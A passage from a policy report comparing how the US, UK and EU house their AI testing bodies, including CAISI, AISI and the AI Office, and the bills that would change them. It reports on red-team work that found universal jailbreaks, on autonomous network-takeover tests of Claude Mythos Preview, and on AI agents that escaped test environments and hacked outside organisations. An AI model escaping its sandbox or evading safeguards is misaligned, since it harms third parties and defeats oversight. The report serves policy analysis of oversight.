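There are good replies to this objection. NIST was in the same department in 2019, when it published unflattering results about a mostly commercial industry. CAISI has also reported findings that don't help promote American models. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model in five of seven tests, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights when it came out. CAISI put GLM-5.2's lag at six months, down from the eight it had reported for DeepSeek two months earlier, and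 it would be unlikely to publish that if it were inventing a widening gap. Moving the team to the energy or defence department wouldn't remove the problem either, because those departments have missions of their own.

The mission probably affects which results the public sees more than it affects the numbers in them. The White House's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and the models named in the evaluations NIST has listed since the 2025 renaming are Chinese. Confidentiality explains some of this, since American companies share unreleased models in private. But an American hospital choosing between two American models learns little from CAISI's public work about which is safer. The 2019 comparison is also less reassuring than it looks, because face recognition mattered far less to the American economy then than frontier AI does now.

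### Whether a small unit can be heard

CAISI's low rank has been a more obvious handicap. In 2026 the administration put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI sits within the Commerce Department, which formally decided to block them. It had apparently tested one of the models a few days earlier, and its head had reportedly been briefed on that model's capabilities. Yet Transformer found that a contest among senior White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders determined the outcome, and that CAISI's evaluations seemed to have had little influence.

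An executive order in June 2026 then gave the classified testing of models' hacking abilities to national security officials. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This may be partly because CAISI's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, but it left one of the government's most important AI measurements with another agency.

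Transformer also noted that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. These lists may undercount CAISI's findings, because it can test in classified settings and companies may not be free to describe what it finds. AISI also has several times CAISI's money and staff, so rank may not be the main reason for any gap in results.

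A defender of the arrangement could reply that a separate agency might have fared no better, because the head of a small independent body may also be left out when the president's closest advisers are fighting over a decision. A hosted team can also gain influence by working with stronger agencies. CAISI takes part in a taskforce of national security experts from across government, and it has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, evaluate AI systems before purchase.

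That second route is close to how the face recognition programme gained its influence. NIST's scores matter because buyers read them and can act on them without asking a minister. A measurement agency therefore suits tests that inform purchasing and technical standards, which move slowly and involve many decision-makers. A team whose main job is to warn the head of government within days would fit poorly there unless it had a direct line to that person.

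### Setting up a hosted team

A ministry choosing this route should first look for a team that already does similar work. Writing guidance on AI does not count, because testing AI takes different skills. A good candidate has tested products whose makers cared about the result, kept its test data private, and published unwelcome findings. NIST's face recognition team clearly meets these criteria. For trends in jobs, the equivalent is a survey team in a statistical office, and for harms in hospitals, it is probably the investigators at a medicines regulator.

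The ministry should then put the added task in writing: which questions the team will answer, for whom, how often, and who can delay a publication. CAISI's tasks rested only on the department's decision, and the next Secretary rewrote them. A written agreement can't stop a determined minister from doing the same, but it makes the change visible and forces someone to defend it. Setting the task in law would give stronger protection, as a bill before Congress in 2026 would have done for CAISI.

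The team's funding needs its own budget line, so that the host agency can't spend it elsewhere without notice and the legislature can see any cuts. The funding should also be recurring. About a third of CAISI's funding in 2026 was a loan from a government technology fund, which makes it hard to hire permanent staff.

Even with these protections, a host can gradually absorb a team. Staff start spending their time on the host's other projects, and regular tests slip, then become occasional. The team still publishes, but mostly results that help the host's mission, and the press office chooses the headline. Transformer reported that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing model assessments in June 2026, and the two that appeared in July were both of Chinese models. A ministry can check for this once a year by asking the team for a list of every test it completed, who requested each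 one, and which results it was not allowed to publish.

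## Creating a new unit inside a ministry

A government that doesn't want an existing agency to absorb its monitoring team can create a new unit inside a ministry. Such a unit has no older mission to compete with, but it begins without staff, contracts or a reputation. Britain's AISI is the best-known example. The government built it in seven months, and ministers have since changed its name, its remit and the ministry it belongs to without passing a law.

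### From taskforce to institute

AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding, as Computer Weekly reported. ("Foundation model" is another term for a general-purpose model.) Its purpose at first was to help the UK adopt safe AI, but its emphasis shifted within six months. In September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and told Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risks from the most advanced models.

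The unit also grew quickly. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. By 30 October it had tripled its research capacity and was working with 11 outside organisations on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI, according to its second progress report (Hogarth, 2023).

In November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave it three jobs: testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. DSIT expected the early tests to cover four areas:

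- skills that could help someone do harm, such as hacking or acquiring weapons;
- effects on society, including biased answers and damage to democracy;
- how well safeguards hold up against attack;
- signs that people could lose control of a system.

Fifteen months later a new government cut back the work on society. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that the body would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other DSIT programmes would handle. He also told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, and set up a team within it to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

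AISI still studies how AI can influence people, so the cut was narrower than it sounds. Its 2025 study in *Science*, which had more than 76,000 participants, examined what makes chatbots persuasive.

### What the UK did differently

A career official heads an ordinary civil service team, which answers to the minister through several layers of management and fills most posts by open competition. The UK changed all three of these arrangements for the taskforce and AISI.

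The chair, Hogarth, came from outside government but knew the field well, having co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. People with research experience took the senior technical jobs. AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. One drawback of hiring outsiders who know an industry is that they often have money in it. Hogarth had been an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic's value has risen enormously since 2023, so selling was expensive, and other candidates might refuse to do it.

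The chair, Ian Hogarth, also reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The government modelled the body on its Vaccine Taskforce and gave it similar delegated authority, so it could settle matters that would normally go to more senior officials. Several of its leaders had also worked closely with the prime minister. Its founding director came from the prime minister's private office, according to the UK government's *Ollie Ilott*. Henry de Zoete, who led the work of setting up the institute, was Sunak's AI adviser, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. These ties continued after the governing party changed. In August 2025 AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became AI adviser to the next prime minister, Keir Starmer, according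 to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

Recruitment probably took the most administrative effort. AI researchers are used to going from application to first day in about a week, which is very hard to do through open competition. British law lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates government hiring, grant exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI used this from 2024:

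1. DSIT made the case that the team had to start fast and that nobody in government had the skills it needed.
2. AISI set up its own assessment, with several technical and behavioural interviews.
3. The Commission tried out "class approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people within agreed limits on the kind of role and the way it chose them.
4. AISI reported regularly on whom it had hired, and the Commission checked that it had kept to the limits.
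5. Once the Commission was satisfied, it expanded the pilot and raised DSIT's allowance.

Many of these jobs are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a 24-month approval for AISI's head of testing. Short contracts suit a field where skills go out of date, and they let people leave industry temporarily. They are less suited to monitoring, because tests have to stay comparable from year to year and the people who designed them may have left.

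AISI also describes itself as designed "like a startup in the government". The slogan has some substance, because scientists share control of the organisation, whereas in a typical ministry they would only advise the officials who decide. According to the Civil Service's *Director AISI*, a 2026 job advertisement, the director and the chief research officer are equal co-leaders of about 200 staff. The director handles policy, security and operations, and the chief research officer decides the scientific direction.

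### What AISI has produced

In its accounts for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) credited AISI with having tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, signed access agreements with the major developers and published the first Frontier AI Trends Report.

The Trends Report is the closest of these to monitoring as Whittlestone and Clark defined it. Published in December 2025, it drew on two years of AISI's tests, so readers could see how models had changed. AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the report showed rapid growth in models' abilities in hacking, biology, chemistry and software engineering, along with improving safeguards.

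A long series of results also lets the AI Security Institute (AISI) check other people's claims about trends. By October 2026 AISI had found that two leading Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI had reported in May that DeepSeek's lag was growing. Both findings can be true, because AISI measured only hacking and CAISI measured overall capability. But a minister who had read only the American result could easily have overestimated the time left to prepare for hackers using downloadable models.

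AISI's free software may prove as important as its tests. Governments, companies and academics use its main product, Inspect, a framework for running evaluations. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) adds that AI safety non-profits across the world have adopted AISI's tools. A new unit elsewhere can start with Inspect instead of building its own framework, and spend its time on the questions it wants to answer.

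AISI also looks for ways around models' safeguards and tells the developers what it finds. Working with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, it found dozens of weaknesses in their protections against biological misuse. Some were universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. In 2026 its testers took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

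It is harder to tell how much safer AISI's work has made people. The figure of 30 models measures output, and much of the praise comes from AISI and its own department. AISI acknowledged after its first year that it could not publish all its results, and it insisted that its tests were not safety certificates. DSIT's accounts put AISI under an outcome called "technology you can trust". The only key indicator for that outcome was the share of adults who had come across potentially harmful content online, a figure that AISI's work would not affect.

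### The Mythos Preview evaluation

In April 2026 one of AISI's tests led to government action within days. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI published its findings on the model six days later.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The institute grades these exercises from non-expert to expert level. No model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

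Each exercise tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attacker has to carry out dozens of steps in sequence. AISI therefore also builds simulated networks, called ranges. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step takeover of a company's network, like the test that Kimi K3 faced three months later. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). It took over the network in three of them, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

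With only ten attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for three successes runs from about 7 percent to 65 percent, so the test showed that the model could take over the network but gave little information about how often it would. The average number of steps is more informative, because failed attempts count towards it too. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos succeeded in six attempts out of ten when AISI tested it in May. Chance alone could explain that rise. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three attempts out of ten, which is firmer evidence of progress because no model had completed it before.

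The ranges, like the network in the Kimi K3 test, had no active defenders, which made them easier than most real targets. Setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model, and AISI had told it to attack and given it access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

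Two days after AISI published its evaluation, the technology secretary and the security minister wrote an open letter to business leaders (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). They cited the Mythos test and AISI's estimate that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, down from every eight. They asked boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting, obtain a basic government-backed security certificate, and sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre. Ofcom, the communications regulator, also wrote to operators of essential services, linking to AISI's evaluation and promising to review their progress (Black, *Letter to operators of an essential service*).

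This was fast and compares well with Washington, where CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models. But the British ministers were only giving advice, and they said it was the same advice they would give about ordinary hackers. They also left out AISI's warning that the simulated networks had no defenders, which made the result sound more general than it was. Anthropic had already announced that the model was dangerous, so ministers could have written a similar letter without AISI. AISI's test gave them confirmation from a body that wasn't selling the product, and its earlier tests showed a trend that one company's announcement couldn't have shown.

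### Where AISI sits now

AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, broke up DSIT on 22 July 2026, eight days after it published the accounts that praised AISI. The UK government's official statement, *Machinery of Government changes*, assigns AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector to the Cabinet Office. Science and innovation went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and digital policy to the culture department.

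AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office alone, but some official sources suggest otherwise. In October, four months after the break-up, AISI's home page still called it a directorate of DSIT, as did the footer of the page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) could also mislead readers, since it addresses the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, at both the Cabinet Office and the new business department. Narayan holds a post in each.

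The move puts AISI closer to the prime minister, and next to a new AI Taskforce responsible for the government's overall AI strategy. But in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop called the break-up a mistake. Reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new computer systems, pay changes and lost work, and DSIT had only just recovered from being set up. Dunlop also doubted that the centre of government would do better with AI, because the government's digital service had struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office.

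AISI changed its leadership during the same summer. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that de Zoete became director in August and that the interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ. There was some continuity, because de Zoete had helped to found the institute and the new chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, had been head of safety in the original taskforce, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. AISI has kept its knowledge more through people than through fixed structures. In September Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a committee's request to meet. The delay overlapped with the reorganisation, but it is unclear whether the reorganisation caused it.

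### What it means to have no law behind it

No act of Parliament establishes AISI or fixes its duties, so ministers have been able to change it on their own authority. Kyle changed its name and remit with a speech and an instruction, and Burnham moved it as part of a wider reshuffle. A prime minister who can abolish a ministry without an act of Parliament could certainly close a unit of 200 people. A government might not even need to announce the closure, since it could let the temporary contracts run out and not replace the staff.

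Responsibility for a subject can become hard to trace, as happened with bias testing. In 2023 AISI planned to examine models for biased answers. In 2025 Kyle took AISI off that work and pointed to other programmes in his department. Seventeen months later the department no longer existed. Someone in government may still be doing the work, but AISI has no legal duty to do it, and a citizen who wants to find out who is responsible has to trace the work through three successor departments.

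In this respect, a new unit is no safer than a team in an existing agency, and may be less safe. Lutnick rewrote CAISI's tasks just as easily. But Congress created CAISI's host, NIST, by law, while AISI's first host lasted little more than three years.

Parliament could guarantee AISI's existence by statute without giving it the power to make companies hand over their models, a power it now lacks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri regard AISI as highly effective, but warn that its way of working depends on developers' goodwill and has come under threat.

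The best argument for doing without a law is speed. The government announced the taskforce in April 2023, found a chair by June and had an institute by November. Legislation is much slower, even without counting the time officials spend drafting it. DSIT introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, and it was still going through Parliament five months later, when Kendall and Jarvis wrote to businesses about Mythos. If AISI had waited for its own act, it would probably have missed much of the period in which it built up its test results.

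Flexibility also helps a unit keep up with the technology. AISI's hacking tests began in 2023 with questions to chatbots, then moved on to capture-the-flag exercises and later to whole simulated networks. A law that described the 2023 tests in detail would have been out of date within a year or two. A sensible law would avoid this, for example by saying only that the body tests advanced AI for serious risks and leaving the methods to the staff.

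AISI's defenders can also point out that it has kept growing through three prime ministers, a change of governing party and the abolition of its ministry. This is encouraging, but all three prime ministers wanted it to exist. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says Burnham has asked companies to work with AISI on new standards and offered its expertise to other countries. Nobody has yet seen what happens if AISI tells a prime minister something he or she badly wants to keep quiet.

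Speed is therefore a very good reason to create the unit without a law, but it becomes a much weaker reason once the unit is established. A three-year-old unit with a settled purpose and a record of useful work gains little from operating without a law, and the lack of one makes it easy to abolish.

### What another government could copy

The UK changed leadership, reporting line and hiring at once, so it is impossible to say which change mattered most. AISI's large budget probably helped too. Still, some of the conditions for its success are easier to reproduce than others.

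AISI's hiring rules are among the easiest parts of its model to copy. They don't depend on anything special about AISI, since the Civil Service Commission has already given other British organisations class approvals, which allow exceptions to the usual hiring rules. Another government would need a law that allows such exceptions and a regulator willing to grant them. Where the law doesn't allow them, ministers could borrow staff from universities while they try to change it.

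Others can also draw on AISI's tools and experience. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, and the UK helped set up many of them. Leung visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own centre the following year.

Any prime minister can appoint an outside chair who reports directly to them, but staying interested for years is harder. If the prime minister stops taking the chair's calls, the arrangement is of little use. A government that can't count on the prime minister's continued interest should probably house the unit in a body with influence of its own, such as a security agency or the finance ministry.

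Recruiting talent is a bigger obstacle. London is home to Google DeepMind, and AISI also attracts people from abroad. The leader of its safeguard-testing team is an American who chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. Some staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages to work there. They came partly because few governments offered anything similar. A second or third country would have to compete with AISI for the same people, and would also need security services that know enough about weapons and hacking to help design the tests.

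The companies' cooperation is the hardest condition to copy. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Sunak in Downing Street in 2023, before most governments were paying attention. Three years later AISI was the only government body outside the US to get Mythos Preview for safety testing. Developers are unlikely to give dozens of governments the same access, because every extra tester adds work and another chance of a leak.

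Even so, the first technical results that the AI Security Institute published came from language models that were already available to the public.

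## Setting up a separate agency, and whether to give it legal powers

A government that wants its monitoring body to outlast the next reshuffle can ask the legislature to make it a separate agency, with duties that a minister can't change alone. A body can be a separate agency without having the power to give AI companies orders, and vice versa, but people tend to argue about both at once because proposals for such an agency often include that power.

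The EU's AI Office can fine companies, even though it is part of a Commission department. By contrast, Congress made the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, fully independent of the transport department in the 1970s, but the board can't order an airline to change anything. It can subpoena evidence and publish findings and recommendations, and the aviation regulator decides how to respond. A separate AI agency could have even less power, and only test the models on sale and publish the results.

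An agency's legal powers can include access, which lets it demand documents or a model to test, and enforcement, which lets it order a company to fix or withdraw a product and punish it for refusing. Crash investigators have access powers but no enforcement powers, and a legislature could set up an AI testing agency the same way.

### The AI Office

The European Commission set up the AI Office by its own decision, published in February 2024. The Office's powers came from a separate law, the AI Act. The Act has bound developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Office could not enforce it until August 2026, about two and a half years after the Office was set up.

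The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists more than 125 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers, policy specialists and economists, working in six units. Only two units, Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety, have names that suggest supervision. The others cover robotics and research, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, has since put the total at more than 140. Over 40 of them work in the AI Safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work*. The Office is also responsible for getting European businesses to use more AI, so it faces much the same conflict of missions as CAISI does at NIST.

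Under the Act, most developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning serious harm across the EU, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Office can demand documents and fine companies. It can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint outside experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or if it suspects a systemic risk. The company must then provide access, which can include source code. The Office can also order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

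The scientific panel of independent experts acts mainly as an early warning system. If its members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, they can send the Office a formal alert, which gives it grounds to open an evaluation. They can also advise on test methods and help with evaluations. The Commission decides whether to act, so the panel can pressure the Office to act but can't compel it to.

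The Office has used these powers cautiously. After making its first formal requests in August, it wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in October about incidents that summer in which their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission asked for more detail and whether the breaches had affected anyone in the EU. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

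The Office's powers may also be too narrow. The Act has exemptions for research, and the agents escaped during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute whether the law covers such cases. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If that argument fails, the Office will have its weakest powers over models still in the laboratory, which AISI has access to by agreement.

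### The American bills

The U.S. Congress's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026) would give CAISI a statutory basis. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with colleagues from both parties on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

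The bill would settle CAISI's existence while giving it almost no power over companies. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) has these main provisions:

- CAISI stays in NIST, with yet another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.
- Companies let it test their models by voluntary agreement, and it has no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority.
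- It can't publish what a company shares without that company's consent, and no American government, federal, state, local or tribal, may use the information to regulate the company's related activities.
- The director decides whether to publish evaluations.
- The director takes part in any White House process on AI policy, and can write directly to the National Security Council and the president's science office.
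- The whole arrangement expires after five years.

The provision on White House access addresses CAISI's low rank, which left it with only a minor role in the decision to restrict Anthropic's models. A right to attend doesn't guarantee influence, but it would make CAISI harder to leave out by accident.

The committee's text of the bill says the Commerce Secretary "may" study moving CAISI out of NIST, which is weaker than Transformer's description of the bill as calling for a study. The study would only cover moving CAISI elsewhere in the Commerce Department or making it an agency of that department. Some lawmakers have discussed the more ambitious idea of moving it to the Energy, State or War departments, which the study would not cover. Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, State has expertise in diplomacy, and War has expertise in military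 uses. Energy looks like the best fit for testing, because neither diplomatic nor military expertise is much help in finding out what a model can do.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also drafted a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the 269-page draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish reports on their models' risks. It would also move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors. That would make CAISI more like a regulator. The draft would have overridden many state AI laws, which lost it the support of most Democrats. In July the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers training models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One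 AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that by November Trahan was rewriting the bill so that stronger state laws would survive.

Other members want the tester to have a veto. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days to look for serious hacking and weapons risks, and could extend that by another 30. A company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This would protect companies from long delays, but if the agency were understaffed, models could be released unexamined.

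The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raised another possibility, a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a federal regulator's supervision.

The November 2026 elections left all of this unsettled. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will lapse. Obernolte hoped Congress would approve a summer AI bill establishing CAISI under the Commerce Department before then, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). If he fails, the bill's supporters will have to start again in a Congress where Democrats hold at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those majorities are well short of the two thirds needed to override a presidential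 veto, so a bill granting stronger powers would need either President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

A modest law on CAISI's status has a better chance of passing. The committee vote was unanimous, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte at a July hearing that CAISI could use more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Until a law passes, the administration can reorganize CAISI as it likes. In October it was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information.

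### The British debate

British ministers declined to give AISI legal powers in 2025. When asked in July whether the government planned to do so, the technology minister, Feryal Clark, said existing regulators should deal with most AI systems "at the point of use" (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Lloyd gave the House of Lords much the same answer in October when asked about binding regulatory functions (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

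This approach works well for a recruitment tool or a diagnostic scanner, because a regulator can tell the employer or hospital to stop using it, but badly for a model that helps a stranger hack a bank. Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that only developers can prevent such harms, so government has to regulate the model itself. Ritchie added that AISI does not already provide this protection, because its role is to understand dangerous capabilities and advise on them.

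Two parliamentary committees considered the question in 2026. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single independent oversight body set up by law. The body would monitor harms, write codes of practice, impose sanctions and serve as the central contact for anyone worried about a use of AI, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

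The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, focused on frontier models. It listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of a legal power to see models, a duty to report incidents and a power to stop a release. The committee praised AISI but did not want to make it the enforcer. Under its plan, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could pause dangerous training or testing, block a release or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

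Campaigners and think tanks had already disagreed about whether AISI should regulate. ControlAI, a non-profit that drafted a bill to ban superintelligent AI, wants AISI to become an independent regulator with the authority to enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* agreed that AISI should be independent of its ministry, but argued that regulating would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body.

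The government has moved a little towards legislation since 2025. In a speech on 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that he planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that this included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Any reporting duty might also fall only on the operators of essential services, the likely victims, and not on AI companies. None of the October measures would give AISI a legal right to see a model.

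| Law or proposal | Who tests | Tester's position | Who can give a company orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office | Inside the Commission | AI Office |
| H.R. 9363 | CAISI | Inside NIST | Nobody |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency | Existing defence agency | National Security Agency, in most cases |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | AISI | Distinct from the regulator | A new regulator |
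| ControlAI | AISI | Independent regulator | AISI |
| Tony Blair Institute | AISI | Independent of its ministry | Not AISI |

### Whether the body that measures should also regulate

The best reason to combine testing and enforcement is that the tester could then stop the release of a model that fails its tests, without first having to convince another organisation that its finding was sound. AISI can tell a developer that a model's safeguards fail, but the developer can release it anyway. Developers told the British business committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

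Car safety is an encouraging precedent, though AI testers depend much more on the goodwill of the companies they test. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration analyses crash tests, publishes the results and sets national safety standards, as AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* notes. It can buy a car from a dealer, and engineers largely agree on how to measure a crash. AI testers are still inventing many of their tests, and to test an unreleased model they often need the developer to remove safeguards and explain odd results.

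Companies might withdraw some of that goodwill if the tester could fine them. Britain's AISI got early access to models while having no power over anyone, which gives this worry some support. But having no enforcement role didn't protect AISI when the Trump administration blocked foreign bodies from testing new American models. In the EU, OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the Commission's questions, though outsiders can't tell how frank they were. The most likely loss, which would be very hard to measure, is help that no law can compel, such as an engineer mentioning that a test has missed the model's most worrying ability.

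H.R. 9363 would address this problem by banning governments from using the information a company shares to regulate that company. The ban has a serious drawback. Suppose CAISI learned from a company's confidential data that its model could help someone make a nerve agent. The director could warn the National Security Council, but American regulators could not use that information against the company and would have to discover the danger some other way.

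Another objection is that enforcement turns a research body into a legal one. A fine has to survive an appeal, so a regulator needs people who can document each step, and it may prefer an old test that stands up in court to a new one that finds more problems. About half of AISI's staff are technical, while around 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on safety, and not all of those are technical. These figures fit the objection but don't prove it, because much of the rest of the AI Office works on research funding and adoption rather than enforcement. The AI Office has also struggled to recruit, and at least two of its staff moved to AISI in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

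A regulator may also avoid looking for results that make it look bad. If it approved a model in March, a test that finds a serious flaw in June is evidence that it made a mistake. This risk is greater when the regulator must approve models before sale. The AI Act does not require the AI Office to do this for general-purpose models, so the Office has few past approvals to defend. The National Security Agency would have many to defend under the Gottheimer bill.

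Testers can have accidents too. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the summer's incidents with AI agents included one that AISI itself had reported. AISI deserves credit for reporting it, but if it were also the regulator, it would have to investigate itself and decide whether to punish companies for similar failures.

It seems better to keep enforcement out of the testing body, though there is little evidence. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and Britain has never tried them. The case for giving the testing body a legal right of access to models is stronger, because a company may resent having to show its model to a tester but need not fear that the tester will fine it.

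The business committee's plan comes close to this, but companies may still become guarded with AISI if its evidence goes to the regulator. One solution is for the regulator to treat AISI's results as a reason to investigate, and to order a fresh test under formal rules before it blocks a release. This would take longer, and the regulator would need some engineers of its own. It would also need the power to suspend a model in an emergency and run the formal test afterwards.

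### What a new agency costs

The biggest drawback of legislation is the time it takes. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the AI Office could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. Laws that grant no powers can be slow as well. A Senate committee approved an earlier version of the Future of AI Innovation Act in 2024, and four senators had to reintroduce it in February 2026, this time to put CAISI into law, according to MeriTalk. Negotiators also tend to attach other disputes to AI bills. The Great American AI Act, for example, became a fight over state laws.

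H.R. 9363 allows only 60 days to establish its centre and three months to appoint a director, which is realistic because CAISI already has staff, computers and agreements with companies. An agency starting from nothing would also need a pay system, secure premises, lawyers and a finance team before it could test anything. A small country could easily spend more on running such an agency than on its tests. It can avoid much of this overhead by converting an existing unit, or by having a separate agency buy administrative services from a ministry.

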